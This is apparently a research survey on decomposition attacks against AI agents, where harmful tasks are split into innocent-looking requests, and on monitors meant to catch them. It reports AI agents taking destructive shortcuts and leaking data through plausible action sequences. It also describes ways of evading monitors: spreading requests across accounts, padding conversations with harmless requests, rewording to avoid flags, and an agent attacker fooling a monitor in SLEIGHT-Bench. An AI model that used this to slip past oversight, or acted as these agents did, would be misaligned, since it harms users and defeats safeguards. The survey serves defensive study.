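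*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) spread 365 harmful tasks over several turns of one conversation, so the agent could see the earlier requests. The attack success rate still rose for all six models tested, by 16 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cleared memory therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, only 30.4% of the tasks were split into parts. The researchers disguised the rest in other ways, so the 16 points don't measure the effect of splitting alone.

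Memory may still help somewhat. When Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their own agents on the tasks from this benchmark, GPT-5-mini refused 24.4% of the multi-turn versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 19.5% and Qwen3-Coder-30B refused 7.4%. All three refused far fewer of the split tasks in DecompBench, between 1.8% and 6.2%. Kothamasu and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the pieces in DecompBench look more innocent. But the other benchmark was designed for continuous conversations, so the agents' memory could also explain some of the difference.

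In a team of agents, one agent can receive the whole request and hand out parts of it to others. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, using harmful tasks for web browsing, desktop use and programming. GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browsing requests when it worked alone and 38% when the software divided the work between two specialist agents. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browsing requests, however the team was organised, and none of the harmful programming tasks.

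Giving every agent the full record of the team's work did little to improve safety. Hagag and colleagues compared this shared memory with private memory in six set-ups, and only one became safer. They say they have no good theory of why the effects varied so much.

The contrast with DecompBench may arise because a team usually includes an agent that has read the user's actual request, and a newer model can refuse at that point. An agent that has only a list of earlier steps must infer the goal from them, which is much harder. This is a guess, since the studies used different tasks and models, but it would explain why an agent can have a complete history and still go along with an attack.

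### Harm from sequences that nobody planned

Agents can also cause harm by combining plausible actions when the user means well. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 jobs in simulated software projects. The users' requests were all legitimate. In 289 of the jobs, an attacker had hidden instructions in the project's files or in a tool's output. Another 186 had no attacker, but the agent could choose a dangerous shortcut. In the remaining 241, the project contained a warning that the obvious way to do the job was unsafe.

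The models caused harm through a sequence of individually plausible actions in 21.0% of effective runs on average. Effective runs exclude those in which the agent achieved nothing useful or refused a job it could have done safely. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 5.7%, and highest for DeepSeek-R1, at 37.6%. The models did some sort of harm in about 74% of effective runs, often with a single bad command, so most harmful runs did not depend on a sequence of plausible actions.

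Sequences mattered most where a harmful result normally takes more than one action. They caused harm in 28.1% of the effective runs on jobs testing for information leaks, but only 8.1% on jobs testing for file destruction. One command can wipe a directory, while a leak usually requires the agent to read information and then send it somewhere.

The rate was still about 20% in the jobs without an attacker, so an attacker's hidden instructions don't explain the result. Missing memory doesn't explain it either, because the agents kept the full record of what they had done during each job. According to Hu and colleagues, the most common cause of harmful runs in general was that the agent misunderstood the task, for example by overlooking a restriction it could have found in the project's files.

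The 21% figure is less certain than the overall rate of harm. In many cases, a language model decided whether a sequence counted, with help from rules that looked for patterns such as reading a secret and then sending it out. People checked a sample of the general verdicts and agreed with 97% of them, but they didn't check the labels for sequences. Hu and colleagues also didn't run the individual actions past separate filters, whereas Kothamasu and colleagues did this with their pieces. "Plausible" therefore means only that an action looked reasonable to the judge.

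The 21% isn't comparable to DecompBench's success rates, because an agent in DecompBench had to complete everything an attacker wanted, while SABER counts any harm on the way to a legitimate goal. The right response for the agent also differs between the two benchmarks. In one SABER job, a user wants to free up space on a shared machine by clearing out one project's old files. One tool moves only those files, and a faster one deletes every project's files. Claude Opus 4.6 used the careful tool and DeepSeek-R1 used the fast one. Refusing would have prevented the damage, but SABER gives an agent no credit for that, because it could have done the job safely.

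## How much do split requests help an attacker, and can a provider see them?

Some agents in DecompBench completed as much as 68% of the harmful tasks when the tasks were split into smaller requests. That figure measures how often the agents complied, not how much an attacker gained. An attacker who could have done the same work with a textbook or a freely available model gained little.

### Completed tasks and added risk

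A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what would have happened without it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers who release downloadable models to compare each one with existing tools. According to the framework, most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether Beam, a new model, helps novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. The trial had only 20 participants, one extreme result had a large effect on the outcome, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help is too strong, because a comparison of two models can't show by itself how much either helps, and a trial this small could easily miss a real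 difference.

Brown and colleagues apply the idea of marginal risk to attacks that use a guarded model. Their measure, misuse uplift, is the share of harmful tasks that the attack completes minus the share that a weaker, unguarded model completes alone.

Other researchers mostly use "uplift" to mean what people gain from AI, but their definitions differ. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND defines it as any improvement in human performance, while the UK's AI safety institute focuses on real-world harm by bad actors. OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one version of a model to the next.

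*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift as a person's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, rather than as the difference between the two. The two measures differ most when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 50% to 53% are both 3 points, but the first is a fourfold increase and the second is a 6% increase. The ratio is more informative for one necessary step in a longer attack, because the chance that the whole attack succeeds grows by the same factor. However, the ratio is infinite for anyone who had no chance without AI, whether AI raises their chance to 1% or to 100%.

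### Two safe models

Jones and colleagues introduced the idea of measuring what a guarded model adds to a weaker one, in a study first released in 2024 and published in 2025. They call a model safe with respect to a harmful task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself, which is roughly what developers test before a release. A model can fail because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough. An attacker with one model of each kind can give the difficult, harmless parts of a task to the strong model and the easy, harmful parts to the weak one. Both models pass their own safety tests, and the strong one never produces anything harmful.

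In Jones and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has a set of models and a limited number of rounds. In each round, the attacker reviews all earlier requests and answers, then chooses a model and sends it a new request. The attacker wins if some output meets a fixed condition, such as being a working malicious program. The attacker must be unable to produce that output alone, since otherwise the models would add nothing. Jones and colleagues consider this inability realistic when the attacker wants to automate the work and can't step in for each case, or when the task is too hard for any human.

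They tested four kinds of task: programs with a deliberate security flaw, sexually explicit images, hacking scripts, and tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician. The table gives success rates for three of them. Each figure for a single model is the better of two attempts, one where it did the task whole and one where it did all the parts itself.

| Task and models | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Both together |
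|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs (Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B) | 0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings (DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts (Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral 8x7B) | 1.5% | 10.8% | 21.5% |

The attempts in which one model did all the parts are an important control. If splitting had merely made the tasks easier, a weak model doing every part itself should have improved a lot, but it didn't.

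The jump from 3% to 43% is the largest that Jones and colleagues found for flawed programs. With the same strong model, the success rate rose from 24% to 50% for Mistral 7B, from 25% to 31% for Mixtral 8x7B, and from 0% to 4% for Llama 2 13B. Jones and colleagues expect combinations to become more dangerous as both models improve. Success rates may well rise, but uplift may not, because a better weak model can do more without help.

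The quality of the evidence varies between the tasks. The researchers judged the images themselves, without knowing which models had produced each one. For the programs and scripts, Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates are less reliable, though judging errors are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. The evidence is weakest for the tweets. The combination did better than either model alone, especially when one set of tweets had to work on two users at once. But GPT-4 played the users, based on old tweets from a Russian disinformation operation, so the result is weak evidence of whether the tweets would persuade real people.

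Brown and colleagues also object that later guarded models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to split them. But *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, a Microsoft study by Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), found that newer guarded models can still help a weaker model complete some harmful tasks that the guarded models refuse to do themselves.

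### Fifty questions that are hard, refused and answerable

To measure uplift properly, Brown and colleagues needed tasks for which an attacker would actually need a guarded model. Their collection, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), takes its name from defences that remember a user's earlier requests. A language model wrote thousands of multiple-choice questions about biology, and the researchers kept a question only if it passed three filters:

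- It had a correct answer that a capable model could find.
- Strong models with safeguards consistently refused it.
- Qwen2.5-7B, a small and freely available model, did no better on it than guessing.

Without the first filter, a wrong answer could be due to a flawed question. The second removes questions that an attacker could ask directly, and the third removes questions that the attacker could answer without help.

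Only 50 questions were left, about 1% of the candidates. The paper reports 4,800 candidates, but the three rounds in its appendix add up to 7,500. The researchers also made 15 questions about cybersecurity. They share BSD only with researchers who apply for access.

When GPT-5 received the biology questions directly, it got 1.3% right, because it refused almost all of them. When Qwen2.5-7B ran the attack and sent GPT-5 only pieces of each question, 45.3% to 50.6% of the final answers were right, depending on the version of the attack. The attack worked even though GPT-5 refused about half of the pieces. It also did better than several established jailbreaks that could send GPT-5 the same number of requests.

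The increase from 1.3% to about 50% overstates the misuse uplift. The 1.3% is low because the researchers selected questions that strong models refuse, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The published examples have four options each, so an attacker who guessed would get about 25% right. The uplift over guessing is about 20 to 26 points, not 44 to 49. Someone who knew the answers to about a third of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 50%.

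A second comparison reduces the estimate further. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it answered the pieces itself, without GPT-5. GPT-5's answers therefore seem to have added between 12 and 23 points, which is still a substantial gain from a model that refuses the whole question.

Splitting has no general advantage on this kind of multiple-choice question. On the less sensitive questions that strong models answer directly, splitting scored worse than asking directly. In DecompBench, by contrast, agents often did better with short steps even when refusals weren't the problem. A multiple-choice question is already short, so there is less to gain from dividing it.

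With only 50 questions, each one is worth 2 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A test of this size can show that the attack beats guessing, but it can't rank two versions of the attack that differ by 5 points. The multiple-choice format also helps the attacker, because it narrows the search to a list of options that a person planning something harmful wouldn't have.

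### A stronger model on the attacker's side

The most important choice in the calculation is the weak model. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four larger models that anyone can download:

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

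Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-72B each scored higher alone than the small model did with GPT-5's help. Help from GPT-5 did not raise Qwen3-235B's score, while help from Gemini 2.5 raised it by 12 points, with an uncertainty of about 6. BSD's questions are "too hard for weak models" only if the weak model is very small. An attacker who could run one of these Qwen models would have had much less reason to split questions for GPT-5.

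Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B gained far more, but partly because they refused some of the questions when they worked alone. Their uplift therefore reflects both the guarded model's knowledge and their own refusals. An attacker with a version that doesn't refuse would gain less. A fair estimate of added risk should use the best model that the attacker can get answers from as the baseline.

Both freely available and guarded models have improved a great deal since this test. The uplift depends on the gap between them, so neither the 20-point estimate nor the zero for Qwen3-235B can be assumed to hold for current models. Even an attacker with a copy of the provider's model could gain something from using the provider's service, because the provider may have faster computers or better tools.

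The gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the strong models refusing fewer of these questions in the first place.

### From correct answers to human attackers

In BSD, a language model plays the attacker in place of a person. Brown and colleagues call such models cheap but imperfect substitutes for non-experts. Trials with people suggest that this substitution can give misleading results, although none of those trials tested split requests.

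AI helps novices a lot with answering questions or writing code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience up to 13 hours for computer-based problems. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the models alone often scored higher than the people using them. A simulated attacker may therefore make better use of a model's answers than a human novice would.

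Almost 90% of participants in that study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If this is typical, many attackers wouldn't need to split their requests.

Laboratory work gave a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants tried a series of laboratory procedures without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so that safeguard can't explain the lack of improvement.

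There were too few successes in either group to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

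The models in both trials date from 2025, and current ones may help more. But BSD measures only answers, so it does not capture the gap between answering questions and finishing physical work. A 20-point gain on a multiple-choice test could mean a much smaller gain in a laboratory. The gap should be smaller for writing software, since the output can itself be the finished product.

### Can a filter recognise the pieces?

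Uplift matters less if the provider can spot the requests and stop them. Brown and colleagues tested this with the guard model Llama Guard 3, which could barely tell pieces of refused questions from pieces of answered ones (AUC 0.60). It did better on jailbreak prompts made from the same two sets of questions (AUC 0.71).

They then trained the guard model on a fifth of the prompts and tested it on the rest. Its AUC rose to 0.76 for the pieces and 0.89 for the jailbreaks, so the pieces remained much harder to recognise.

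An AUC of 0.76 is still too low to justify blocking requests. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with this AUC catches about 9% of harmful pieces when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The test also favoured the defender, because the training and test examples came from the same attack. A provider usually has to recognise attacks it has no examples of.

In another respect, the test was unusually hard. The "harmless" prompts came from WMDP, so they also concerned the science behind dangerous weapons. The filter had to separate very sensitive biology from slightly less sensitive biology, whereas most real traffic involves neither.

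More recently, Pramod and colleagues found that guard models reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 on a different collection of split requests, so the 0.60 may not be typical of guard models today. But their collection is easier, since many of its sequences contain something openly harmful well before the end. Their results therefore don't show how a newer guard model would do on BSD.

### Remembering the most suspicious requests

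A provider can also judge users instead of requests. The simplest way is to give a monitor each user's latest requests, but a monitor can read only a limited amount of text at once. If a user sends many ordinary requests, the earlier suspicious ones no longer fit.

Brown and colleagues therefore built a stateful monitor that keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones. It works in four steps:

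1. The trained guard model gives every request a suspicion score.
2. The system stores up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring requests, from all their sessions.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored requests together and decides whether the user seems to be pursuing something harmful.
4. If it decides so, the system refuses the user's further requests.

This method needs little storage and only one extra use of a language model per request. It relies on harmful pieces looking at least slightly more suspicious, on average, than ordinary requests. A piece that looked completely ordinary might never enter the memory.

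The benefit depended on which model read the stored requests. The AUC rose from 0.71 without the memory to 0.86 with it for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues attribute the larger model's advantage at judging several requests together to its greater ability to reason about the text it is given. A provider therefore probably gains little from keeping a history of requests unless a capable model reads it.

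#### False alarms

Ordinary requests mixed in with the harmful ones still cause many false alarms. Brown and colleagues measured this at a setting that catches 90% of the harmful cases. When one request in ten was harmful, only 19% of the users flagged by the memory-based monitor were attackers. When one in a thousand was harmful, the figure was 14%. At least four out of five flags therefore fell on honest users. (The paper also lists a "false-positive rate" for each case, but these numbers are the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of honest users who were flagged.)

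For the filter without a memory, the share of flags that were correct fell from 16% to 0.3% over the same range. Brown and colleagues take this seemingly far worse result as strong evidence for the memory, but the filter's figures appear to count requests, while the memory's count users. The share of the filter's flags that are correct can therefore fall as harmful requests become rarer, even if the proportion of attackers among users stays the same.

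The memory's figures are also suspiciously steady. They hardly change when harmful requests become as rare as one in 4,000, or when the monitor has to catch 99% of attackers instead of 90%. In the main test, no simulated user had sent more than 400 requests. If the same limit applied here, at least nine in ten attackers at the lowest rate would have sent no harmful requests, and a monitor could catch 99% of attackers only by flagging nearly everybody. The improvement in AUC is better evidence that the memory helps.

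#### Invented users with one account each

The researchers simulated the users in this test by drawing each user's requests at random from their two sets, so an honest user asked only pieces of WMDP questions. Real people ask follow-up questions, change the subject and return to old projects. A real attacker might be easier for a monitor to recognise, because the requests would build on each other, but the monitor might also flag a student's long project as an attack. Only a test on real traffic could show how often each happens.

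The memory also works only if the provider can connect all of an attacker's requests to one account. Brown and colleagues argue that opening and switching between accounts takes effort and can itself look suspicious. Sun and colleagues studied attackers whose accounts the provider can't link, and all ten defences they tested either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests.

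Neither the scores for the memory nor the formula for misuse uplift includes the attacker's effort. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) suggests how a developer could include it. The developer has testers try to get past the safeguards, estimates how much work this takes, and enters the estimate into a numerical model of uplift. A monitor that often catches attackers could then count as useful even if some get through, because each ban delays the attacker. BSD doesn't provide the numbers for this calculation. An AUC measures how well a monitor separates attackers from honest users, but not how many answers an attacker collects before being flagged.

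## Do monitors that read the whole sequence catch the harm in time?

Once an agent has emailed a stolen file, the provider can't recall it. A monitor that detects the attack one message later may help the provider close the account, but it hasn't prevented the theft. AUC usually doesn't show whether detection came in time, because it depends on the highest score each conversation received, regardless of when that score occurred.

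In tests, monitors that read whole conversations detect most decomposition attacks, usually before the attacker achieves their goal. But they often flag a conversation before the agent has done anything harmful, and they flag too many honest users.

### Scoring a growing conversation

Such a monitor is usually a language model with a short instruction, for instance to rate how malicious the user's overall aim is from 1 to 10. When a new message arrives, the monitor reads the conversation so far and returns a new score. If σₜ is the score after message t and θ is the threshold for a flag, the flag comes at

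t* = the smallest t for which σₜ ≥ θ.

Suppose a monitor's scores after each of five messages are 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9. With a threshold of 6, it flags the sequence at the third message, and with a threshold of 9, at the fifth. A lower threshold gives earlier flags but also catches more honest users.

This rereading takes a lot of compute. If a conversation has 30 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages in total, compared with 30 for a monitor that reads each message once.

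### DecomposedHarm and cheap monitors

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Chen, Joshi and colleagues tested whether small, cheap models could monitor whole sequences of requests. They built their dataset, DecomposedHarm, by splitting harmful tasks from an older benchmark for agents into requests that look harmless, and people checked the results. The agent part of the dataset has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful sequence has three to thirteen requests, and a label marks the one at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. In 479 of the harmful sequences, this is the last request.

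The monitor read the user's requests one after another and estimated the probability that the user wanted something harmful. Chen and colleagues compared ten models as the monitor, with instructions that ranged from a plain question to a set of worked examples. A small model given worked examples or told to reason step by step beat models trained to reason at length, and it cost much less to run.

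That was in 2025, and newer models may not need the same help. Pramod and colleagues gave the same instructions to two models from 2026, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Worked examples made both worse. Gemma's AUC fell from 0.945 with the plain question to 0.907 or 0.839, depending on the examples. Step-by-step reasoning helped Gemma slightly, hurt Qwen slightly, and made the monitors write 38 to 113 times as much text. The comparison isn't exact, because these monitors also read the results of the agent's tool calls.

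The finding that small models can work as monitors has held up better. A monitor with 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.94 when it read the whole conversation. Reading the whole conversation rather than only the current message raised the AUC of all nine models that Pramod and colleagues tested both ways, by 0.03 to 0.09. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports a similar result for hateful picture stories made one image at a time. A monitor that read the accumulated requests caught most cases and rarely flagged harmless ones.

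Chen and colleagues also found that random harmless requests between the harmful ones made attacks harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues ran a milder version of this test, in which each gap had a 50% chance of containing a harmless request. This lengthened the average harmful conversation from 30 to 42 messages, but the share of attacks the monitors caught fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The effect could be larger in conversations that run to hundreds of messages.

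DecomposedHarm gives a monitor full credit for any flag up to the labelled request, even a flag on the first request. A monitor can therefore score well on an attack without seeing any evidence of it.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark that also penalises early flags. They used Gemma 4 to simulate the agent and its tools in the DecomposedHarm sequences, and added prompt injections from another benchmark. Together with control cases in which the agent refuses, these make up about 6,200 trajectories. They tested 17 monitor configurations on these trajectories, varying what the monitor read and what it had to judge.

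A monitor earns credit for an attack only if its first flag falls in the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it executes the attacker's goal. In the phishing trajectory from the introduction, the main events are:

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says it will look up a company's employee portal | too early |
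| 14 | Drafts a phishing email | too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email | in the window |
| 51 | Logs in with a stolen password | in the window |
| 68 | Emails financial data to the attacker | in the window |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | too late |

A flag at message 71 comes too late to prevent the attack. Flagging the portal search at message 1 would stop it, but a new employee might run the same search, so the monitor would also interrupt a lot of honest work. Even the phishing email does no harm until someone sends it.

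The end of the window is rather generous, so a flag inside it doesn't mean the monitor prevented all the harm. A first flag at message 68 earns full credit because the monitor checks an action before the agent carries it out, so the provider can still protect the financial data. But by then the agent has already sent the phishing emails, collected passwords and broken into the portal.

### High AUC, poor timing

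The table shows how six of the monitors performed on decomposition attacks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor model. "Attacks flagged" includes attacks flagged at any point in the conversation. The last two columns count only attacks first flagged in the harm window.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged | In window, best threshold | In window, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
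| Quotes that another model call picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| The agent's latest action, with Chen and colleagues' plain question adapted | 0.91 | 94% | 34% | 34% |
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The overall aim of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
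| The user's aim, with Chen and colleagues' plain question | 0.95 | 94% | 14% | 3% |

The monitor that judged the overall aim had the highest AUC but nearly the worst timing. Even the monitor with the best timing raised its first flag within the window for only half of the attacks.

The figures for the best threshold are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues picked each monitor's threshold on the same harmless trajectories they used to measure its false-positive rate, which they capped at 10%. A provider has to set the threshold before it sees the traffic, as in the last column. Other monitor models did somewhat better, but none solved the problem. Qwen3.6 reached at most 54% with the best threshold and 40% with one set beforehand.

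### Are the early flags mistakes?

No monitor flagged more than 3% of attacks late. With the threshold set beforehand, the monitor that judged the agent's latest action using the whole conversation as context flagged 74% of attacks too early and 21% in the window, and missed 4%. It therefore flagged about 95% of attacks before the agent had executed the attacker's goal, but its false-positive rate was 13%, over the limit.

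The low timing scores are misleading for a provider that only wants to stop attacks. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's passwords. Two more were on actions already harmful, where the label came a few steps late, and only one was plainly unjustified.

Some early flags also missed the window by a single message. The window can only open with a message from the agent, but the monitor that judged the overall aim often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, that monitor's share of well-timed flags rose from 17% to 41%.

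Flagging preparation can still block legitimate work. A company that trains its staff to recognise phishing may ask an agent to draft the same email an attacker would, and the false-positive rate on the benchmark's harmless tasks may not be a good measure of how often a monitor would stop such users. There is also little evidence at that stage, so a human reviewer could struggle to confirm the flag.

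An agent may also refuse on its own. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful trajectories up to the first harmful step, then had the agent refuse that step. With most models, the monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies before the agent had done anything harmful. These flags prevented no harm, because the agent refused anyway, though a provider might still want to know about these users. With most models, the monitor that judged the overall aim scored the refusal itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because the agent's explanation confirmed that the requests looked malicious.

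### Attacks with a clearer turning point

Monitors time their flags much better when the harm starts with one distinct action. The window for prompt injections was typically only two messages long, yet the monitor that judged the agent's latest action in the context of the whole conversation flagged 95% of these attacks within it. Decomposition attacks have a median window of ten messages, so the poor timing on them can't be due to a short window. Suspicion grows gradually in a split task, and there may be no clear moment when preparation turns into harm.

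*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of misbehaving programming agents, supports the same conclusion. In its generated trajectories, an agent with a legitimate job does something it shouldn't, such as copying secrets to an outside address. The benchmark counts a flag as timely if it comes on the first bad step or within three steps after it, and gives no credit for earlier flags. GPT-4.1-mini, reading each step in context, flagged 95% of the bad trajectories, and 89% of those flags were timely.

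A set of 847 fixed text patterns also caught 86% of the bad trajectories, but only 23% of its flags were timely, about the same as picking steps at random. It flagged 78% of the harmless trajectories too, because the patterns matched ordinary code.

A monitor can prevent an action only if the agent has to wait for its verdict. A provider might accept that delay mainly for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier in the company's programming agent that targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In a decomposition attack, however, the irreversible action may be sending an ordinary email, and the monitor needs the earlier messages to detect the harm.

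### One harmful session in ten thousand

Even a monitor that detects attacks in time can be unusable if attacks are rare. If 100 out of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate would flag 90 harmful sessions and 99,990 harmless ones.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 99,990 |

Only 90 of the 100,080 flags are correct, fewer than one in a thousand. If the provider blocked every flagged session, it would interrupt about 1,100 legitimate sessions for each attack it stopped.

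Pramod and colleagues set the 10% limit for their benchmark, partly because most of their monitors could meet it. It is not a known setting of any deployed service. They also checked three monitors against a 2% limit on both kinds of attack. In five of the six cases, no threshold met that limit, because too many harmless trajectories had received the highest scores and even the strictest threshold flagged them.

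*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this problem to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that a detector of computer break-ins is useful only if its false-alarm rate is very low. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor in the example would still flag 111 harmless sessions for every harmful one. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, recommends accepting many false alarms and having human analysts sort through them. That may work inside one company, but few providers could review 100,000 of every million conversations.

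Test sets can hide the problem of false alarms because they contain so many attacks. Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8.1% of trajectories were bad, as in their larger test set, 60% of their best monitor's flags would be correct. If one trajectory in 10,000 were bad, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, only about one flag in 600 would be correct.

Much lower false-positive rates are possible for some purposes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's safeguard against jailbreaks refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. But if each session contained twenty queries and refusals were spread at random, about 1% of harmless sessions would contain a refusal. The figure also doesn't show how well the safeguard would detect split requests, since Anthropic designed it for a different attack.

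The same safeguard checks traffic in two stages. The first check uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the example, a second monitor that kept 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones would leave 81 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about one in 13 would be correct. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same harmless requests, the second check will remove fewer false alarms.

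### Conversations spread over several accounts

Reading the whole conversation helps little if the attacker starts a new one for each request. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested this with hacking exercises in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). An ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack at a modest false-positive rate when all the pieces were in one conversation, but only 20% when they were spread over separate accounts.

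The researchers then built a stateful monitor that works across accounts, unlike the user-level detector in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which follows one account at a time. The monitor groups similar conversations, and when a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together. About 99% of traffic skips this second step, so most users notice almost no delay.

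With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests, which may be why the ordinary monitor's catch rate was so much higher here than the earlier 20%.

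Both monitors got worse as harmless traffic increased, and the real ratio of harmless to harmful traffic could be far higher than a hundred to one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also report that their monitor detected attacks about 30% sooner. However, they counted each missed attack as detected at the very end, so catching more attacks improves the figure even if the monitor catches none of them sooner.

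### Simulated trajectories and unlisted harms

One model wrote all the tool results in the DecomposedHarm sequences and all the agent messages that Pramod and colleagues added to them. The model was told the attacker's goal, so its text might have contained clues for the monitors. To test this, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful trajectories without telling the model the goal, and one of the monitors flagged 40 of them instead of 42. That makes one likely source of clues less worrying, but real tools return messier results than simulated ones, and real users change their minds.

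The start of the harm window is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 labelled the first harmful commitment in each decomposition attack. A second model labelled 40 of the trajectories and chose exactly the same message in 27. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful trajectories, Claude Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action, so the timing scores exclude them.

The simulated attackers also never react to the monitor. When Pramod and colleagues had a model reword stored attacks to avoid a flag, the model succeeded in at most 5 of 40 cases, but it couldn't change what the agent had done. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a test in which the agent is the attacker and can choose actions that fit its cover story. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of that test's 40 attacks on all ten attempts, at a false-positive rate of 1%. An attacker who splits requests falls between these cases, since they can't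 write the agent's actions but can choose what to ask for next.

No list of rules can cover every harm, so a monitor may also encounter attacks that its rules don't mention. The guard model Llama Guard 4, for example, has no category for an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave. It did much worse on prompt injections (AUC 0.80) than on decomposition attacks, and replacing its categories with the benchmark's list of rules didn't help with the injections.

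Asking a monitor about malicious intent in general doesn't solve this either. The monitor that judged the overall aim of the conversation had an AUC of just 0.52 on prompt injections, close to guessing, because the malicious instruction appears in the conversation whether or not the agent follows it. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action reached 0.985 given the same conversation. Judging actions therefore seems to transfer better to attacks that a monitor's designers didn't anticipate. But Pramod and colleagues expect even good results on their benchmark to overstate real safety. A harm that nobody thought to list is likely to be missing from both the test and the monitor's rules, so the score wouldn't show that the monitor misses it.

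## Does tracking how steps depend on each other work better than reading the history?

A monitor that reads a whole conversation receives every message, whether or not it is relevant to the agent's next action. Provenance tracking records where each piece of data came from and which later steps used it, so a safeguard can look up what an action depends on. This takes little compute and can avoid interrupting harmless work. But most of the evidence that it works better than reading the history comes from cases researchers constructed for the purpose.

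### A certificate, a note and an email

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Each action is ordinary, but together they leak the private field. The agent may also have worked on a public document in the meantime.

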